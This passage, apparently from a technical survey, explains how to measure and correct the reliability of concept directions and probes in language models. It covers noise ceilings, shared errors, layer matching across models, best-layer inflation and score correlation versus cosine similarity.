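In the first version, the extra coordinates add noise but no separation, so a wider model needs more texts to reach the same ceiling. In the second, they add both in proportion, so width has no effect. The model that stores every coordinate twice fits the second version exactly. Real models could be anywhere between the two or outside them, and Varshney points out that we can't tell which from measurements at one width. Comparing model sizes therefore requires measuring the ceiling in each model.

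### Correcting an agreement score for noise

The formula above gives the cosine between directions that each use half the data. Varshney describes it as the agreement between two independent runs, but if each run had its own n texts per group, the error variance would be half as large and the expected cosine would be 1/(1 + 2/κ). To get from the measured cosine h between halves to this value, one can use the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing:

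r = 2h / (1 + h)

Substituting h = κ/(κ + 4) gives r = κ/(κ + 2) = 1/(1 + 2/κ), where r is the reliability of a direction computed from all the data.

Noise lowers the agreement between two different directions in a similar way. Let the true directions be u and v, and suppose their estimates have independent errors. The dot product of the estimates still averages u · v, but noise increases the squared lengths from ‖u‖² to ‖u‖²/r₁ and from ‖v‖² to ‖v‖²/r₂. Therefore

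observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. The next table applies it to two directions with a true cosine of 0.45 and the same κ.

| κ | Cosine between halves | Reliability with all the data | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Observed cosines of 0.30 in one model and 0.44 in another could therefore reflect the same true agreement. But even at κ = 4, noise alone would reduce perfect agreement only to 0.67, so a cosine of 0.30 still implies that the true directions differ.

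We can apply this to the steering vectors for faithful reasoning, where Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine between contrastive and synthetic vectors of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B and 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B. The two vectors come from different texts, so it is reasonable to assume that their errors are independent. Since a true cosine cannot exceed 1, a value of 0.80 suggests that both vectors in the 12B model have a reliability of at least 0.64. If the true cosine were also 0.80 in the 4B model and the synthetic vector there were nearly free of noise, the contrastive vector would need a reliability of about 0.11. Contrastive vectors computed from two halves of the model's responses would then have a cosine of about 0.06, which could be checked by splitting the responses. The value of −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B is harder to explain by noise, because a true cosine of 0.80 would shrink that far only if at least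 one vector were almost pure noise.

### How many texts does a direction need?

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) has the largest measurement of reliability. Language models wrote 1,000 pairs of short stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty versus deception. Each direction is the difference of means between the two sides of a contrast. The table gives the range of medians for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

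| Stories per side for each direction | How they drew the two sides | Cosine between separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Independently | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | Independently | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | In matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | In matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 |

For k times as much data, the general Spearman–Brown formula is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.43 with 8 stories, it predicts 0.92 for 128, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, but the measured cosine is higher, and the remaining noise is about a quarter of what the formula predicts. Matching probably explains the difference, since the stories in a pair start from the same premise. In these data, matching seems to reduce noise about as much as using four times as many stories would.

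Reliability also varies between concepts in the same layer. In all three models, the directions for truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5 per cent to converge. Directions generally converged more slowly when the two sets of stories used similar words. One explanation is that such contrasts shift the activations less. Another is that some of the fast-converging directions partly represent vocabulary, which is easy to estimate but not what the researcher wanted.

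A ceiling computed from random halves of a collection of texts only covers variation within that collection. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write the stories, and directions from one model's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87 with directions from the other's. Each direction was based on about 500 stories per side, so sampling noise should have lowered the cosine by less than 0.01. The rest of the gap comes from systematic differences between the two models' stories, and more stories from the same models would not remove it.

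Adding texts to only one group soon stops reducing sampling noise by much. For groups of n₁ and n₀ texts with equal variance, the variance of a difference of means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. With 50 examples of a concept, increasing the comparison group from 50 to 5,000 texts only about halves that variance. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, for differences of means, logistic probes and support vector machines. But the proof holds the concept examples fixed, so it doesn't include the noise from choosing them.

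### Accurate detection with an unstable direction

High accuracy on new texts doesn't guarantee a reliable direction. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from only 8 stories, the directions ranked a story about the concept above one about its opposite 81 to 93 per cent of the time, but the cosine between two such directions was less than 0.5.

In the same model, two estimated directions can each separate the groups well and still have a low cosine with each other. If an estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, projecting activations onto it separates the two groups by cρ standard deviations. Suppose ρ is 10 and c is 0.3. The groups are then three standard deviations apart, and the direction correctly ranks a pair of texts, one from each group, 98 per cent of the time. But a second direction estimated from separate texts, also with a cosine of 0.3 to the true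 one, would have a cosine of only 0.3² = 0.09 with the first.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measures both quantities for positive and negative sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In each language, native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages about 25 topics, each pair with one pleased message and one annoyed one. The study used ten topics to select a layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen in half, keeping all the pairs on a topic together. The ranges below cover four models.

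| Language | Cosine between halves, differences of means | Cosine between halves, probe weights | Probe accuracy (chance is 50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 97 to 100 per cent |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.33 | 77 to 87 per cent |
| Yoruba | 0.11 to 0.43 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 62 to 74 per cent |

In Yoruba, the directions barely reproduce, although the probes detect sentiment better than chance. An agreement score of 0.2 between two methods would be poor in English, but in Yoruba it could be about the highest score possible given the noise.

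The ceiling is also an estimate. For the smallest model in Yoruba, the cosine between halves ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, depending on which topics the study used to select the layer and which to evaluate it. Correcting an agreement score with such a value is pointless, because a reliability near zero can turn almost any observed cosine into a large one, and a negative reliability doesn't have the real square root that the correction needs.

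High reliability doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept either. When the study averaged over tokens in Yoruba text, the directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.94 at layer 2 of one model. But the direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length, so it mainly represented sentence length. The study therefore excluded layers where the overlap with sentence length was 0.15 or more.

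#### Why probe weights are noisier

Differences of means reproduced better than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that the study could compare. In 17 of them, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between the two methods excluded zero. The comparison somewhat favours differences of means, because the study selected the layers where those differences agreed best and used a single penalty for all the probes.

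Still, there is good reason to expect this result. A textbook probe gives extra weight to low-variance directions, which also amplifies small errors there. It also has to estimate the variances from the same texts, and there are often fewer texts than coordinates.

A stronger penalty should help, and *RAPTOR* argues theoretically that logistic probes need one to recover stable directions in high-dimensional spaces. As in the hallucination study, accuracy is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports training accuracies of 98 to 100 per cent for a truth probe at four penalty strengths, from strong to zero. Because the probe's direction depends on the penalty, the study uses a different estimator for its main analysis.

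### When another concept agrees almost as well

A low ceiling can make it hard to tell which concept a direction represents. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed differences of means between emotional and neutral recordings for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model. There were 800 recordings per emotion but only ten speakers, so Kuli built each direction from five speakers and compared it with directions from the other five.

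At layer 24, the direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the two groups of speakers and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. The direction for happiness had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Only the direction for sadness was clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

The cosine between anger and surprise is 0.60, which taken alone suggests a moderate relation. If surprise reproduces about as well as anger, the corrected cosine is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, so the two directions are nearly the same apart from noise. Much of this similarity may come from comparing both emotions with neutral speech. A probe in the same layer separated anger from surprise with 87.5 per cent accuracy on new speakers, so the model does distinguish the two emotions.

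If the 800 recordings were independent, a direction computed from half of them should be quite stable. The cosine of 0.65 suggests that most of the noise comes from differences between speakers, and for that noise the sample size is the number of speakers, which is ten. Cosines between different emotions were about a third lower when Kuli used separate speakers for each direction than when every direction used all ten. Kuli attributes the higher cosines to speaker identity, but reusing the same neutral recordings in both directions may also have raised them.

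### Errors that two directions share

The correction for attenuation assumes independent errors. Two directions from the same texts share errors, which can raise their cosine far above the ceiling.

This is easiest to see with two differences of means of the same size that have a fraction s of their texts in common. That fraction of their error variance is shared, so if r is the cosine expected from separate texts, the expected cosine is

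r + s(1 − r)

With s = 0.75, two directions that contain nothing but noise have a cosine of 0.75.

This matters for studies that measure stability with cross-validation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between probe weights was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median for differences of means was 0.99.

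Any two of those versions share three-quarters of their training data. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.96 on separate data, but 0.82 and 0.84 correspond to only about 0.28 and 0.36. The formula is exact only for averages, so the conversion is rough for probes, but it still suggests the weights are much less stable than they look. Mehrafarin and Konstas also compared the weights with a vector almost identical to the difference of means, and found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. With the rough reliabilities above, noise could lower the cosine between two otherwise identical directions to between 0.5 and 0.6, so it explains only part of this gap.

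The bootstrap has a similar problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains a probe for each moral concept on 32 pairs of sentences, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. It then resamples the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, each time retraining the probe and taking its cosine with the original. It counts a direction as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

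A direction computed from resampled data includes all of the original direction's error plus about as much new error. For differences of means, the expected cosine between the two directions is 1/√(2 − r), where r is the expected cosine between directions computed from separate data. This is 0.71 even if the original direction is pure noise, and a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an r of only 0.44. If probes behave similarly, a threshold of 0.8 is too lenient.

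Shared errors can also come from using the same texts in two versions of a model. Varshney computed a refusal direction from 89 prompts per group in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then again after rounding the model's weights to 8 bits. The two directions had a cosine of 0.9999, although directions from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of only 0.983. Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed the activations, so both directions contained nearly the same errors. With 4-bit weights, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, three standard deviations below the 0.980 between directions from separate halves of the prompts in the 4-bit model. Varshney concludes that the direction really rotated, which is convincing because shared errors should have raised the cosine.

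Texts can share errors without being identical. The three-language study translated its Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting directions with the original ones. All fifteen cosines were above the value expected if the directions agreed perfectly and their errors were independent. In one model, the cosine for Hausa was 0.89 and the expected value was 0.81. For messages that were written in English and machine-translated into Hausa, the cosine was 0.52 and the expected value was 0.77.

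#### Fitting the two methods on separate halves

Most comparisons between methods fit both to the same texts, which can be misleading. If the labels were assigned at random, there would be no concept to find, but the cosine between the difference of means and a probe with a very strong penalty would still be close to 1. For either method, the cosine between directions fitted to separate halves of the texts would average zero.

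The remedy is to split the texts into halves 1 and 2 and fit both methods, A and B, on each half. The agreement score is then the average of cos(A₁, B₂) and cos(A₂, B₁), so the two directions in each comparison have no texts in common. Dividing by the methods' own reliability gives

true cosine ≈ agreement across halves / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂))

All of these directions use half the data, so the Spearman–Brown step isn't needed. For example, if the cosine across halves is 0.25 between the two methods, 0.80 within one method and 0.35 within the other, the corrected value is 0.25/√(0.80 × 0.35), or 0.47. It is best to average each cosine over many random splits before dividing. Each split should keep related examples in the same half, such as both members of a contrast pair, all texts on one topic or all recordings of one speaker.

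Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used such a ceiling in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They asked models to assess patients' diabetes risk and varied the stated costs of missed diagnoses and false alarms. One direction represented a higher cost for missed diagnoses and the other a higher cost for false alarms. The two should be opposed if the model represents which way each cost should shift its decision. Liu and colleagues compared the cosine between them with the cosine between estimates of one direction from separate halves of the patients, rather than with 1. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions stayed near this ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. However, both directions were estimated from the same patients, so shared errors may have raised the cosine between them.

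For probes, splitting the data can change what the method estimates as well as how noisy the estimate is. If the regularization parameter C stays fixed, as is common in software, halving the number of texts doubles the penalty's weight relative to the average loss, which moves the probe toward the difference of means. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that more data only reduces noise, so for probes it is safer to report cosines at several sample sizes than to extrapolate from one.

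## Which layers of two models should be compared?

The agreement between two methods can change from layer to layer, so a comparison of two models depends on the layer chosen from each. Models often differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can fall at different relative depths. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that layer 24 is 86 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 71 per cent of the way through Ministral-3-8B. Researchers use several rules to match layers, but none guarantees that the matched layers are at the same stage of processing.

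| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Same layer number | A given layer does the same work however many layers follow it |
| Same fraction of depth | Models spread one sequence of stages evenly over their layers |
| Layer where the two groups of texts separate best | Separation has a clear peak, and the peak marks the same stage in both models |
| Functional landmark, such as the layer by which a decision is final | Experiments can locate the landmark reliably in both models |
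| Whole curve over layers | No single layer is needed, but the curves still need a common depth scale |

### Layer number and fraction of depth

The best evidence for matching layers by fraction of depth comes from models in one family. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. The most accurate maps were between layers at about the same fraction of depth. The models have 28 and 48 layers, so layer 14 of the small one corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one.

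In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the layers of 24 models from five developers. For each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 2,048 web texts, then counted how many neighbours two layers had in common. This method works even when the models have different widths. In every pair of models, layers at similar fractions of depth shared more neighbours on average than other layers did.

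But the stages are spread unevenly. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the Llama model corresponded to a few in Mistral. They suggest that models of any size need their first 15 to 20 layers to parse the input. Layer 15 is 19 per cent of the way through the Llama model but 47 per cent of the way through Mistral. When two models differ greatly in depth, it may therefore be better to match their early layers by number than by relative depth.

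How well layers match also depends on the texts used to compare them. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which has the same number of layers, so layer number and fraction of depth both pair each layer with its exact counterpart. On web text, the two models were similar at all depths. On prompts that test instruction following, their late layers were much less similar. Many concept directions come from such prompts, so a match based on web text may not hold for them.

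### How a direction turns with depth

Even if two layers match overall, a particular concept may be at a different stage in each. Henry (second version, August 2026) tracked this for 17 concepts in 29 models. At each layer, he divided the distance between the two group means by the spread within the groups. He then cut the curve at its low points, so that each segment contains one peak of separation. A concept has 2.2 segments per model on average.

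The 0.285 reported earlier is the mean cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of such a segment, and 0.970 is the reliability ceiling. Henry measured this ceiling at the peak of separation, where directions are easiest to estimate, so the ceiling at the start of a segment is probably lower. Noise alone is still unlikely to explain the low cosine. If the true direction didn't turn at all, the reliability of the starting estimate would have to be about 0.08 to produce a cosine of 0.285.

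The amount of turning is harder to compare between models. Mean cosines ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, but a direction can turn further over a longer segment, and the cosine had a correlation of −0.53 with segment length. Dividing the curve differently would therefore change the cosines for the same models. Measuring turning per layer avoids much of this problem. Directions turned most per layer in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and least in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, so picking a layer one too early or too late matters more in a shallow model.

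Concepts also settle at different depths. Across 23 models, the main segment for specificity ended at a median depth of 61 per cent of the way through the model, and the main segment for certainty at 96 per cent. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the last segment always ends at the final layer. Still, a single fraction of depth is unlikely to suit every concept.

#### The search for a special layer

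Henry's first version proposed using the layer just after a segment, where the direction has supposedly settled. He calls this the handoff layer. To test it, he removed the concept direction from the activations and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Removal worked better at the handoff layers than at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69 per cent).

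However, handoff layers are never earlier than the peaks, and removing a direction at a later layer leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. The first version's control for depth did not rule this out, though it seemed to, because it removed the direction at only one layer, which was shallower on average, while the main experiment removed it at every handoff layer. In the second version, Henry used one control layer at a similar depth for each handoff layer. Removal then worked better at the handoff layers in 263 of 493 combinations, or 53 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. Depth explains the advantage at least as well as settling does.

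| Claim in version 1 | Position in version 2 |
|---|---|
| The settled layer adds 32.5 percentage points of suppression beyond the effect of depth | Withdrawn, because the advantage disappears with matched controls |
| The direction stays stable through the remaining layers | Withdrawn, because Henry measured only one step past the segment |
| The mean cosine across that step is 0.942 | Corrected to 0.828, after excluding cases that compared the final layer with itself |
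| Models with different types of attention differ in whether the handoff layer works better | Withdrawn, because the difference disappeared with 29 models |
| Effects change at a size of 400 to 500 million parameters | Withdrawn, because small models vary too widely |

These corrections changed the mean cosine from 0.233 to 0.285, but the finding that directions turn still holds. The study no longer supports a rule for finding one privileged layer.

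#### What turning does to an agreement score

If two directions rotate together from layer to layer, the cosine between them doesn't change, so rotation is a problem mainly for comparisons between layers. Kocielnik and colleagues used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking in four models. The absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at a distance of eight layers it was close to chance. The only exception was a direction averaged over the model's own responses in a risk-seeking or cautious role, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with its counterpart 14 to 16 layers away.

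Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless compare steering vectors from different layers directly, because all layers write to the same residual stream. This is reasonable when the cosine is high. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors for three of their four cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other despite coming from layers as far apart as 12 and 41, and a change in direction between layers would have lowered those values. But a low cosine is ambiguous. When they compared vectors from different datasets, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others, which could be because of its dataset or its layer.

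Agreement within a layer can also change with depth, because two methods' directions don't always rotate together from layer to layer. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, directions based on similar kinds of text, such as two sets of task instructions, grew more similar between about 25 and 50 per cent of depth, then stayed about as similar. In a straight-line fit for the task instructions, the absolute cosine rises by 0.72 over the full depth of a model. A difference of 15 percentage points in relative depth, like that between layer 24 of Qwen and layer 24 of Ministral, would then change the cosine by 0.11. The true error would be larger in early layers and smaller in late ones, where the curve is flat. For directions from different kinds of source, such as task instructions and the model's own choices, the cosine barely changed with depth.

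An average over matched layers is less sensitive to a small mismatch. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend computing the cosine in each layer and averaging the cosines, instead of first averaging each method's vectors over layers. The two procedures' results differed by a factor of about eight. They attribute this to directions turning from layer to layer, but turning alone can't explain it. If a method's directions in different layers are all perpendicular, and the two methods have a cosine of 0.5 in every layer, the averaged vectors also have a cosine of 0.5. Differences in sign are a possible cause, since cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in an average of the vectors but not in an average of the cosines' absolute values.

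### The layer with the best separation

Another option is to use the layer where a probe detects the concept best, but probes often do nearly as well at many other layers. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best of ten layers, averaged over three concepts, was layer 14 in their Llama model, 18 in Qwen and 24 in Gemma. The layers they had used in Qwen and Gemma scored within 0.004 of the best, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. When scores are this close, a little noise can move the peak by several layers.

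The choice of layers also depends on how separation is measured. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that ranking layers by Cohen's d (the difference between group means divided by the spread within groups) picked scattered layers, while cross-validated detection picked a continuous band.

The layer where a concept is easiest to detect also may not be the layer where its direction has the most influence. In one test with the speech model Whisper, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that a probe for speakers' gender was most accurate at layer 9, but steering was most beneficial at layer 23. The correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was almost exactly zero. For speakers' age in another model, HuBERT, the probe was most accurate at layer 13 and steering was most beneficial at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. Researchers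 therefore have to check whether the best layers for detection and steering coincide for each model and concept.

### A functional landmark in Llama and OLMo

Another way to match layers is by the effects of intervening on them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It takes pairs of similar requests, one more harmful than the other, copies activations from one request into the model's run on the other, and measures how far the activations move along the refusal direction. They should move toward refusal when harmful content is added and away from it when that content is removed.

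He summarised the results with an asymmetry statistic. His published figures fit this formula, where each effect is a size without its sign:

A = (effect of adding − effect of removing) / (effect of adding + effect of removing)

In Llama at layer 16, the effects were 0.142 and 0.014, which gives a statistic of 0.82. The statistic measures the effects of interventions, not the cosine between directions.

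| Layer | Llama | OLMo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 (from unrounded values) |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

Llama and OLMo both have 32 layers, so comparing them at layer 16 matched both the layer number and the fraction of depth. At that layer, it seemed possible to push OLMo both toward and away from refusal, but Llama only toward it. However, removing harmful content had a consistent effect in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, where it still had one in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's decision was already fixed by layer 16. He therefore repeated the comparison at layer 12, before the decision is fixed in either model, and the difference between them shrank by three-quarters.

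The explanation is plausible, but the remaining difference of 0.26 is very uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for it, and Llama's interval at layer 12 runs from −0.47 to 0.03. Two experiments at that layer also gave quite different effects of removing harmful content in Llama, −0.11 and −0.57. He acknowledges that he could have chosen another layer between 8 and 14. One could also pair Llama's layer 12 with OLMo's layer 16, since removal has a consistent effect at both. The difference would then be −0.08, so even its sign depends on which layers are paired.

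The models still differed in another way at layer 12. When Reblitz-Richardson copied only the part of the activations that lies in the space of moral directions, he reproduced 85 per cent of the full effect on refusal in Llama and 43 per cent in OLMo.

An agreement score would have the same problem. Whether the model will refuse may already be determined by layer 16 in Llama but not in OLMo, so two methods for finding a refusal direction at that layer could agree more in one model only because refusal is determined earlier there. A landmark, such as the layer by which refusal is determined, can reveal this difference, but finding one takes many interventions, and most concepts have no obvious point of decision.

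For most comparisons, plotting the agreement score at every layer against fraction of depth is safer than comparing a single pair of layers. If one model's curve is higher throughout, the choice of layer hardly affects which model shows more agreement. If the curves cross, the result depends on the rule used to match layers, and a single pair would not show this.

### Why the best layer looks too good

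Reporting the highest score over all layers inflates the result, just as picking the best-matching latent from a dictionary does. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the chance cosines in them are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the 32 cosines then averages about 0.21.

| Independent layers | Average of the highest chance cosine | Value that the highest exceeds 5 per cent of the time |
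|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

A cosine of 0.3 in a layer chosen beforehand would be three standard deviations from zero. If it is instead the highest cosine among 32 layers, it is barely significant at the 5 per cent level, and if it is the highest among 80, it is not significant. Comparing best layers therefore slightly favours the deeper model.

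Neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the average maximum would be 0.14. How quickly a direction changes from layer to layer doesn't determine the effective number of independent layers, because two directions can change together while the cosine between them stays the same.

Because chance level also differs between layers, the highest cosine will often come from the layer where it means least.

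Measured inflation varies widely. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports inflation of at most 0.010 for a hallucination detector. But in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the model's output but was worse once the layer was chosen on separate data. These are detection scores, so the figures don't carry over to cosines. Inflation is generally larger when each layer's score is noisier.

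#### Choosing the layer on separate data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer with one set of texts and compute the score with another. Bajwa and Poesio cross-validated a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers of their model, using only the training texts. They kept both members of each contrast pair in the same fold and chose the layer with the best cross-validation score, taking the earliest if there was a tie.

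A single split wastes data, and its result depends on how the data happen to be divided. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model for the one that best represents demographic identity. It splits the data in half 200 times, each time choosing a location on one half and scoring it on the other. An agreement score could be computed the same way, by choosing the layer with the highest cosine on one half of the texts and reporting that layer's cosine on the other half.

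As in dictionary searches, using separate data removes only the inflation caused by sampling noise, so the same search over layers is still needed with directions for unrelated concepts.

#### Repeating the choice in every permutation

A permutation test can account for the choice of layer. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues study whether models converge on similar representations. They compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest similarity. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle which inputs in one model correspond to which in the other, each time searching all the pairs of layers again and keeping the new maximum. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, which preserves the correlations between layers.

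After many shuffles, they set a threshold c, for example the value that only 5 per cent of the maxima exceed. The calibrated score for an observed maximum T is

(T − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if T is below c

With a threshold of 0.29, an observed maximum of 0.30 becomes 0.01 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.30.

The same idea works for agreement scores. One shuffles the concept labels, recomputes both directions at every layer and records the highest cosine. The two methods should again use separate halves of the texts so they don't share errors. If the original analysis also chose between token positions or penalties, each permutation has to repeat those choices.

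## Does a low cosine mean that two directions do different work?

Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 may rank a set of texts almost identically or in almost unrelated ways, because the cosine weights every direction in activation space equally. In a real layer, activations vary far more along some directions than others, and later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others.

### Score correlation

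Suppose we use two directions u₁ and u₂ as detectors, so that a text with activation h gets the scores u₁ · h and u₂ · h. Over many texts, the covariance of the two scores is u₁ᵀΣu₂, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Their correlation is therefore

score correlation = u₁ᵀΣu₂ / √(u₁ᵀΣu₁ · u₂ᵀΣu₂)

If the activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between their projections onto two directions equals the cosine between those directions. Otherwise the correlation and the cosine can differ widely. The unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.954) have a cosine of 0.3.

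| Variances of the two coordinates | Cosine | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the second detector's score is 0.3 times the first coordinate plus 0.954 times the second. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, so it contributes about three times as much variation to the score as the second coordinate. The second detector therefore mostly measures the first coordinate, which is all the first detector measures.

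Instead of estimating Σ, one can run the model on a set of texts, record both scores for each text and correlate them. With 1,000 independent texts, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03.

The correlation between two directions' scores depends on which texts one uses. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, the difference of means (1, 1) and the probe (1, 1/9) had a cosine of 0.78. Their scores have a correlation of 0.60 within each group of texts. If the group means differ by (6, 6) and we mix the groups in equal numbers, the correlation rises to 0.93, because texts with the concept score higher on both directions. A high correlation over labelled examples may thus show only that both directions detect the concept. If the directions are meant for monitoring, a sample of ordinary traffic is more informative.

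Score correlation also has a higher chance level than the cosine in an anisotropic layer. For two uniformly random directions, the spread of the score correlation is about 1/√d_eff, while that of the cosine is about 1/√d. Where one coordinate holds nearly all the variance, almost any two directions give strongly correlated scores, positive or negative, because both scores mainly reflect that coordinate. The comparison therefore needs a baseline of score correlations between random directions on the same texts.

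### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe's weights read a concept from an activation, whereas a steering vector shifts the activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two transform differently when the coordinates change. For example, if we double the first coordinate of every activation, a difference-of-means steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, although we have only changed the units.

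Score correlation avoids this problem for two probes, because the change in Σ compensates for the change in the weights. For two differences of means, the quantity that stays the same is the cosine after whitening. Whitening multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. (Standardisation equalises only the variances of single coordinates.) The whitened cosine is

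v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₁ · v₂ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂)

For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.954), with coordinate variances of 100 and 1, the cosine computed with the inverse covariance is 0.03, although the score correlation is 0.95. The vectors are nearly interchangeable as detectors but very different as shifts, when shifts are measured against the ordinary variation in each coordinate. Adding (1, 0) moves an activation by a tenth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate, while adding (0.3, 0.954) moves it by almost a full standard deviation in the second.

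Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix Σ converts the probe into a shift that can be compared with a difference of means. With variances of 1 and 9, the probe (1, 1/9) becomes (1, 1), which equals the difference of means. The conversion removes the disagreement caused by uneven variance. With real probes, some disagreement will remain because of noise and the penalty on large weights.

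Whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so researchers have to add a constant to its eigenvalues. The whitened cosine then depends on that constant.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a different correction, based on how a model turns its final activation λ into a prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ). If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of Aᵀ, each λ · γ stays the same, and so does each probability, but most cosines change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives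 no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine over one computed after such a transformation.

To choose among the possible inner products, Park and colleagues require that concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English versus French and male versus female, be at right angles. They also assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept says nothing about the other. These conditions still leave d free parameters, and Park and colleagues set them to the simplest values, which gives

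⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

This causal inner product amounts to whitening with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The same matrix turns a direction between unembedding vectors, such as from "king" to "queen", into a steering vector. In LLaMA-2 7B, adding the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the relative likelihood of "King" and "king" unchanged.

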